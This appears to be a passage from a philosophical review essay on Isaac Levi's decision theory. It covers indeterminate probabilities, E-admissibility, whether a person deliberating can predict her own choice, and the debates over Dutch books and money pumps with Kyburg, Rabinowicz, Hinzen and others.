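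The example relies on the fact that averaging two probability assignments can destroy independence. Levi gave his answer in 1980 and repeated it in 2007. When probabilities are indeterminate, he held, one event is irrelevant to another if learning about the first leaves the set of permissible probabilities for the second unchanged, even if individual members of the set change. In the coin example, if every *y* from 0 to 1 is permissible, the range for the next toss is 0.4 to 0.6 and stays there however many heads she sees, so she never learns anything. Someone who permitted only 0.4 and 0.6 wouldn't learn either, so convexity isn't the cause.

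Levi accepted this kind of result, and in 2002 he criticized Kyburg for trying to avoid it. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a black ball from one of them, and Smith has no idea which. Kyburg reasons that a ball has a 0.9 chance of being its urn's majority colour whichever urn it comes from, so Smith should give urn C a probability of 0.9. Levi objects that if Smith's probability for urn C could have been anything from 0 to 1 before the draw, it can still be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. If Smith had started with a range of 0.2 to 0.8, he would now have one of about 0.69 to 0.97. Kyburg's answer is closer to what most people would say, but it requires abandoning the usual rule for updating on evidence. Because Levi keeps that rule, he has to accept that people must rule out some probabilities before they can learn anything from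 evidence.

### Choosing without a single probability

Levi's first test for a choice is *E-admissibility*. An available option passes if it has the highest expected value under at least one permissible assignment. In an invented example with the coin, option A pays 1 on heads, B pays 1 on tails, and C pays 0.55 for sure.

| Probability of heads | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Best option |
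|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | A |

If she permits only the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, C is never best and she must gamble. If she also permits every probability between them, C is E-admissible too. Levi then lets her compare the worst that could happen under each E-admissible option, and C's worst outcome is the least bad.

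Kyburg and Pittarelli complain that convexity can make people needlessly indecisive by letting in extra options. Here it makes her less indecisive, because without C, the sure payment, she would have two equally risky gambles and no way to choose between them. Taking C seems quite sensible when she doesn't know the bias, even though she would never take it if she did.

Levi made a similar-looking point against Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who proposed choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value. In his 1982 example, a spectator at a tennis match can take one of two bets or refuse both. The first bet wins 55 if the first player wins and loses 45 otherwise. The second loses 46 if that player wins and gains 54 otherwise. Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule she would refuse both, but Levi points out that at least one bet has a positive expected value whatever the player's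 chance of winning. This can't be his whole argument, since C is also never best for either possible bias of the coin. The examples differ because some permissible credal probability favours C, while none favours refusing both tennis bets.

A rival test, maximality, keeps an option unless some single other option beats it under every permissible assignment. C passes this test even if only 0.4 and 0.6 are permissible, and adding averages of permissible assignments never changes the result. The dispute over convexity therefore matters for Levi's test but not for maximality. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, objects that maximality can keep an option that is not best under any permissible probability, such as refusing both tennis bets.

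In 2007 Levi still endorsed convexity. He mentioned new objections from Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane but left them for another occasion. Later work shows that his test, E-admissibility, does not require convexity. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) defines the test for any non-empty set of probability assignments, convex or not. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives conditions on a person's choices that hold exactly when she follows E-admissibility, and others for maximality. Someone can therefore accept Levi's rule for choosing and agree with Kyburg about the averages.

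Indeterminate probabilities also help with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies that it is less likely. For Levi, black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3, so both bets in each choice are E-admissible. If people then compare the bets by their lowest expected value over the possible contents of the urn, they will prefer red ($33) to black ($0) and "black or yellow" ($67) to "red or yellow" ($33). But if they compare the worst payoffs, no bet comes out ahead, because every bet can pay nothing. Levi leaves the choice of comparison to each person's values,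 so his theory permits the common preferences but doesn't predict them.

The same freedom can cost her money. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues from a series of bets that a perfectly rational person always has definite probabilities. A similar argument can be made with the coin. One bet wins $55 on heads and loses $45 on tails, and another does the reverse, so taking both guarantees $10. If the bets are offered one after the other, under Levi's theory she may refuse the first because heads may have a probability of 0.4, and the second because it may have a probability of 0.6, and so give up a certain $10. Levi held in 1985 that choices made in separate problems need not fit the same probability, and under his test she could not refuse both bets if she faced them at once. If she knows during the first offer that the second is coming, what she should do depends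 partly on whether she can predict her own later choice.

### Admitting ignorance to other people

Sahlin, a philosopher at Lund, defends Levi's way of representing ignorance in his essay for the 2006 volume, despite their earlier dispute. Olsson describes the essay as part of a "Socratic" approach to decisions, in which experts gain trust by admitting what they don't know. Sahlin separates the risk of a bad outcome from *epistemic risk*, which comes from ignorance about that risk. Genetically modified food carries epistemic risk, for example, because its long-term effects are unknown. He thinks the precautionary principle, though vague, allows regulators to reduce epistemic risks.

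An expert who reports a range tells the public more than one who reports its midpoint, but this supports indeterminate probabilities in general, not convexity. An expert who knows that the coin's bias is either 0.4 or 0.6 would leave out some of what she knows if she said only "between 0.4 and 0.6". She should report the possible chances as well as her credal probabilities, and she can do so because Levi distinguishes between the two.

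### Chances and ranks

The formula for the coin assumes that someone who knew the chance of heads to be 0.4 would give heads a probability of 0.4. Levi calls this step *direct inference*, and he requires that the person also know that anything else she knows about the toss makes no difference to the chance. D. H. Mellor, a Cambridge philosopher, grounds the step in an account of chances as propensities, dispositions that would show up in the frequencies of endlessly repeated trials. He argues that Levi's view of how chances fix credal probabilities differs less from its rivals than Levi thinks. This doesn't strengthen Kyburg's objection, since the calculation needs only the step itself.

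Wolfgang Spohn, of the University of Konstanz, doubts that probability is the right measure of belief. His *ranking functions* give each possibility a number for how firmly a person disbelieves it, or 0 if she doesn't disbelieve it. For the coin, heads and tails might both have rank 0, landing on its edge rank 3, and flying off into space rank 10. She believes a proposition if every possibility in which it is false has a rank above 0. Beliefs can then differ in strength, whereas Levi's full beliefs are all equally certain and differ only in how hard they are to give up.

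In a fair lottery, some ticket must win, so at least one ticket's winning must have rank 0. If a person treats all the tickets alike, every ticket's winning has rank 0, and she doesn't believe that any particular ticket will lose. This avoids the problem Levi's acceptance rule has when someone asks about one ticket at a time. But ranks can't be multiplied by payoffs to give an expected value, so she would still need probabilities to decide what a ticket was worth. Spohn accepts that belief and probability may need separate theories with no principles connecting them, but Levi can't, because his acceptance rule makes new full beliefs depend on probabilities.

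## Whether a person deciding can predict the choice

Levi held that a person deciding what to do cannot also predict which option she will choose. His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. No essay in the 2006 volume takes this thesis as its main subject. Wolfram Hinzen, a philosopher of language, gives it one section, and it comes up in a dispute about choices made in sequence in the essay by Wlodek Rabinowicz, of Lund University. Levi set out his case in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), which replies to a 2002 article by Rabinowicz rather than to his essay in the volume.

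### A weak thesis and a strong one

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take the train or the bus to work. She can be certain that she will take one of them, but on the weak version of Levi's thesis she can't be certain which, because every available option (every act she now has the power to choose) must remain a serious possibility for her. This is hard to deny, since if she fully believes that she won't take the bus, she is no longer deciding whether to take it.

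On the strong version, she shouldn't assign any credal probability to her taking the train. This rules out even an indeterminate probability, which would permit many values, because Levi wants her to permit none. He credits Wolfgang Spohn, who defended a similar view in 1977, and Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to this position. The strong version is much more surprising than the weak one, since people who haven't made up their minds often say that they will probably take the train, and they seem to mean something by it.

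Both versions apply only to the options she is choosing between now. Her husband may predict that she will take the train, and she may predict what she will choose next week, because she can't make next week's choice yet.

### A bet on one's own choice

Levi's argument for the strong version starts from a bet. The woman prefers the train. Someone offers to sell her, for $9, a ticket that pays $10 if she takes the train and nothing if she takes the bus. She now has four options.

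| | She buys the ticket | She refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the train | Gains $1 | No change |
| She takes the bus | Loses $9 | No change |

She prefers the train anyway, so her best option is to buy the ticket and take the train. The same is true at any price below $10. Levi then reasons as follows:

1. She would pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $10, so her betting rate for taking the train (the price divided by the prize) is 1.
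2. If her betting rate is also her credal probability, she is certain that she will take the train.
3. By the weak thesis, an act she is certain she won't perform is not available to her. The train is therefore her only available option.
4. The same reasoning works with more options. If the train and a tram tied for best, she would be certain that she would take one of them, and the bus would not be available.
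5. Every available option would therefore be admissible, and principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out.

Levi admits that this conclusion isn't contradictory. But he assumes that principles of choice should sometimes rule out an option, so he gives up the probabilities instead.

The second step needs more argument, even by his own standards. He says that a probability of 1 can fall short of certainty. If someone tossed a fair coin forever, the share of heads would settle at one half with probability 1, but he still counts other results as serious possibilities. He thinks the woman's case is different because her fair price is exactly $10, without even an infinitesimal discount. But by the usual calculation, a ticket that pays $10 if the share of heads settles at one half also has a fair price of exactly $10.

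Rabinowicz objected in 2002 that the person deciding might be willing to buy the ticket and take the train together, but not to buy the ticket on its own. If the ticket costs $10, the best she can do is break even, so any doubt about whether she will take the train is a reason to refuse. Levi answers that she cannot have this doubt, because if buying the ticket and taking the train is one of her options, she must believe that she will do both if she chooses to. A separate bet would belong to a different situation, where she had no control over how she travelled. She could then assign a probability to taking the train, but she wouldn't be deliberating about it.

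This answers the objection as Rabinowicz put it, but the betting rates have a further problem. Suppose the train is worth only $2 more to her than the bus, and the ticket pays $10 if she takes the *bus*. She would pay up to $8 for it and then take the bus. Her betting rates would be 1 for the train and 0.8 for the bus, and a prize of $100 would raise the bus rate to 0.98. These rates measure how easily a prize would change her choice, and they can't be her probabilities because they add up to more than 1.

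Rabinowicz had made a similar point about ties. If she liked the train and the bus equally, he argued, Levi's reasoning would make her certain that she would take each one. Levi replies that a tie doesn't determine what she would pay for either ticket. But if someone offered her only one ticket, she would pay almost $10 for it, since she could make it win without giving up anything she preferred.

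Levi can accept much of this, because he offers the argument only on the assumption that betting rates and credal probabilities coincide. If they don't, he allows that she may assign a probability to taking the train without contradicting herself. But he thinks that probability would be a "useless epiphenomenon", since credal probabilities are for calculating expected values, and she doesn't need this one to work out whether the train is better. The strong thesis therefore depends on whether such probabilities are ever useful.

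Probabilities for one's own acts may be useful when a person's choice is evidence about her circumstances. In the story Death in Damascus, a man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he knows that Death has predicted which he will choose and is waiting in that city. The surer he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes how Brian Skyrms models such deliberation. The man assigns probabilities to his own acts, uses them as evidence about where Death is, recalculates his expected values and moves towards the act that now looks better. Levi thought these probabilities had no use of this kind.

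Levi would probably object to how the story sets up the choice, as he does with Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a demon has put a large prize in a box only if it predicted that the woman would take that box alone and leave a second one. Suppose she has a 0.99 probability of making whichever choice the demon predicted. To decide, she needs the reverse, the probability that the demon predicted one box *if* she takes one box. This is also 0.99 if she thinks the demon was equally likely to predict either choice, but 0.5 if she gives a prediction of one box a probability of only 0.01. She therefore needs a probability for the prediction, which also commits her to one for her own choice. Levi concludes that this is not a proper decision problem. But someone telling the story could supply the reverse probability instead. She could then apply Levi's preferred theory, which uses the probabilities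 of consequences given each option, without predicting her choice.

### Hinzen's objections

Hinzen (2006), in *The mind we do not change*, wants principles of rationality to help explain how people think, much as a grammar helps explain how they speak. He grants that Levi's thesis is intuitive if the principles are meant to help people monitor their own decisions. But if the principles can't both predict a choice and guide it, he argues, one could equally conclude that they are for observers who want to predict and explain choices, and are no use to the person choosing.

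Using a principle of rationality to predict a choice doesn't conflict with using it to decide, however. Levi restricts only what the chooser may predict, so the woman's husband could use a principle to predict that she will take the train while she uses it to decide. Levi's separate reason for denying the principles a predictive role is that people so often fail to follow them. Hinzen replies that people also produce ungrammatical sentences, because their memory is limited, yet linguists still use grammar to explain speech, and reasoning might be similar. Hinzen's reply is a fair challenge to Levi's view of what principles of rationality are for, but it doesn't show that the woman can predict a choice she is still making.

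Hinzen's other objection concerns the thesis directly. A person who was certain that the train was better and that she would choose rationally would also be certain that she would take the train, so she would have no choice left to make. Levi therefore tells people not to make the "smugness assumption", his name for assuming that they will choose rationally. Hinzen finds it bad enough to be told that one acts irrationally, and harder to accept that one must not assume one will act rationally.

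Levi asks the person deciding to leave the matter open until she has chosen, not to expect a bad choice. This makes his view less odd, but still somewhat odd. She may have taken the better option every morning for ten years. Anyone else who knew this would be confident that she would do the same today, but she alone can't use it to predict her choice.

Hinzen also suspects that the thesis gets its appeal from the ordinary meaning of "choice", which seems to exclude deterministic prediction. He thinks that common words are a poor guide to what people are, and that how people differ from robots is for science to discover. But the weak thesis requires only that a person not know the result while she is still deciding, so her behaviour could still be determined.

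The index to Olsson's volume gives pages for predicting one's own choices only in Hinzen's section and in Levi's reply to Rabinowicz, which suggests that Levi said little about it in his reply to Hinzen.

Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects it and the main arguments for it, including those from betting and from principles with nothing to rule out. A reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), agrees that some of these arguments fail but holds that he overlooks the best one. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis and attribute some of the dispute to terminology. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* similarly argues that the thesis holds on a model that ties credences to behaviour such as betting, but that the model can trivially be extended so that the thesis fails. This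 diagnosis fits the train example well.

### Losing money one step at a time

Levi does let people predict their *later* choices, and Rabinowicz's essay is about the possible consequences of such predictions. Philosophers often defend a rule for beliefs or preferences by arguing that anyone who breaks it would accept a set of deals that guarantees a loss. When the deals are bets, the set is called a Dutch book. Suppose a woman gives each of two incompatible events a probability of 0.5, but gives "one or the other" only 0.75. By her own probabilities, $0.50 is a fair price for a $1 ticket on each event, and $0.75 is a fair price for a $1 ticket on "one or the other". If she buys the first two tickets and sells the third at these prices, she loses $0.25 whatever happens.

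Those bets are simultaneous, but a Dutch book can also be spread over time. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, uses an example from David Christensen. A woman fears that by tomorrow something like brainwashing will lower her probability for a claim to 1/2 or less. She thinks this has a 1/5 chance of happening, and that if it does, the claim will still have a 3/4 chance of being true.

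1. Today she pays $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if her probability falls.
2. She also pays $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true. The bookmaker will refund the $15 if her probability doesn't fall.
3. If her probability does fall, the bookmaker offers her $10 tomorrow for the second ticket. By then this seems a fair price to her, or a generous one, so she sells.

If her probability falls, she gains $4 on the first ticket and loses $5 on the second. If it doesn't, she loses the first dollar. Either way she is $1 poorer, although she had good reason to distrust her future opinion.

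Levi had objected that she could foresee this and refuse today's bets. Skyrms replied that the bookmaker might make tomorrow's offer whatever she did today. If every bet carried a small bonus, refusing today's bets would only lose her the bonuses.

### The money pump with repeated offers

A *money pump* exploits preferences that run in a circle. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz uses an example from George Schumm to show how a sensible person might come to have such preferences. Three boxes, X, Y and Z, each hold a red, a blue and a green Christmas ornament, in shades that differ slightly from box to box. A woman can distinguish only the larger differences. She prefers Y to X for its blue ornament, Z to Y for its green one and X to Z for its red one.

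She starts with X. A trader offers to swap it for Y, then Y for Z, then Z for X, charging $1 each time, which is too little to change her preferences. If she accepts every offer, she has her original box back and is $3 poorer.

If the trader leaves as soon as she refuses an offer, she can protect herself by *backward induction*, working out her last choice first. At the third offer, she would swap Z for X. At the second, she would expect trading Y away to leave her with X and $3 less, so she would keep Y. At the first, she can then expect to pay $1 for Y and trade no further, so she accepts.

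Similar reasoning helps a woman with indeterminate probabilities who is offered the two opposite coin bets one after the other. Suppose she compares E-admissible options by their worst payoffs. She will take the second bet if she has taken the first, since the two together guarantee her $10, and refuse it if she has refused the first. She can predict both responses, so at the first offer she is choosing between $10 and nothing, and she accepts. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, reports a similar correction to Elga, who had suggested that a person comparing options by their lowest expected values would refuse both bets in his series. Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that with backward induction she would accept both, and Elga agreed.

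Rabinowicz discovered in 1997 that foresight doesn't help against a persistent trader. There are still three occasions for trading, but if she refuses an offer, the trader repeats it on the next occasion. Her final position depends only on how many times she trades: X after none, Y less $1 after one, Z less $2 after two, and X less $3 after three.

| Occasion | Trades so far | Result if she trades now | Result if she refuses now |
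|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | X less $3 | Z less $2 |
| Third | 1 | Z less $2 | Y less $1 |
| Third | 0 | Y less $1 | X |
| Second | 1 | X less $3 | Z less $2 |
| Second | 0 | Z less $2 | Y less $1 |
| First | 0 | X less $3 | Z less $2 |

In every row she prefers the result of trading. The results for the first and second occasions assume that she will trade on every later one, which follows from the rows above them. She therefore trades three times and ends up with X less $3, even though she foresaw this outcome.

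### Whether she could have refused every offer

Levi's *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002) denies that this shows her to be irrational. In its main argument, which Rabinowicz quotes, she can trade or refuse at the first offer but can't yet control what she will do later and "can only predict" it. Refusing all three offers would leave her better off, but it was never one of her options. Someone offered simultaneous bets can refuse the whole set at once, so accepting a Dutch book means passing over an available option that was certain to turn out better. Levi compares the $3 to a tax on her preferences. Changing them to avoid the tax would be like deciding that the grapes one can't reach are sour.

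In 2007 Levi linked self-prediction to the question of which plans a person deciding can choose. In his view, if she can settle a later choice now, it is among her present options and she can't predict it. If she can only predict it, she doesn't control it, and a plan that includes it isn't an option for her.

Rabinowicz accepts that she did not have the option of refusing everything in his original case, so in 2006 he changes the case. In the new version, she could make a binding decision on all three offers at the start, but she always considers offers one at a time. She can now refuse everything, just as she can with simultaneous bets, and in both cases she loses only because she doesn't consider the deals together. He concludes that neither kind of argument can prove that a rule is rational in itself. Both can only identify the rules that a person needs to follow if she wants to make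 her decisions separately without risking a sure loss.

He also notes a difference between the two cases that involves Levi's thesis. With successive offers, she can predict how she will respond to later ones. With simultaneous bets, Levi's thesis seems to prevent her from predicting any decision she is still making, so she has to ignore the other bets to consider one by itself. In 2014 Rabinowicz compared this to wearing blinkers and concluded that arguments from simultaneous bets are weaker than those from successive offers. People do put off decisions until later, but they have little reason to ignore a bet in front of them.

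Levi replies in the 2006 volume, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, that her deliberation is irrational if she controls the whole sequence and refuses to consider all her options. He says this holds even if the options she ignores are no better, and whether the offers come together or in turn.

The reply deals with the amended case, but it would leave Levi needing another defence of the laws of probability. If the mistake is to consider bets separately, a Dutch book no longer shows anything wrong with the woman's probabilities, since she could keep them and refuse the package. Rabinowicz points this out himself, and adds that Levi asks too much, because nobody considers every available option. He suggests a weaker requirement: if she considers an act and some available acts are sure to turn out better, she should consider at least one of those. Someone who takes the offers singly meets this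 requirement, because she considers neither accepting all of them nor refusing all of them. This seems too lenient, because she can foresee that she will pay $3 to get her own box back, which is a good reason to consider the offers together.

Levi had a simpler reason for thinking circular preferences irrational. If offered all three boxes at once, she could not choose rationally, because she would prefer another box to whichever one she picked. Rabinowicz answers that some circles are "benign", meaning that a box may be worth choosing from the three even though she would prefer one of the others in a choice between just those two. This is plausible for the ornaments, where each box is best in one colour and no box stands out. It would be less plausible if she had no reason to pick any of the three.

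Money pumps still have defenders, including Gustafsson (2022), who presents them in *Money-Pump Arguments* as a way to show that circular preferences are irrational. Others have tried to remove time from the argument by making the trades simultaneous, but Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that this version faces objections parallel to those against sequential trades. Adrian Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, argues against Gustafsson that a money pump must take place over time. If Piper is right, defenders can't avoid Levi's question about how much the woman controls when she hears the first offer.
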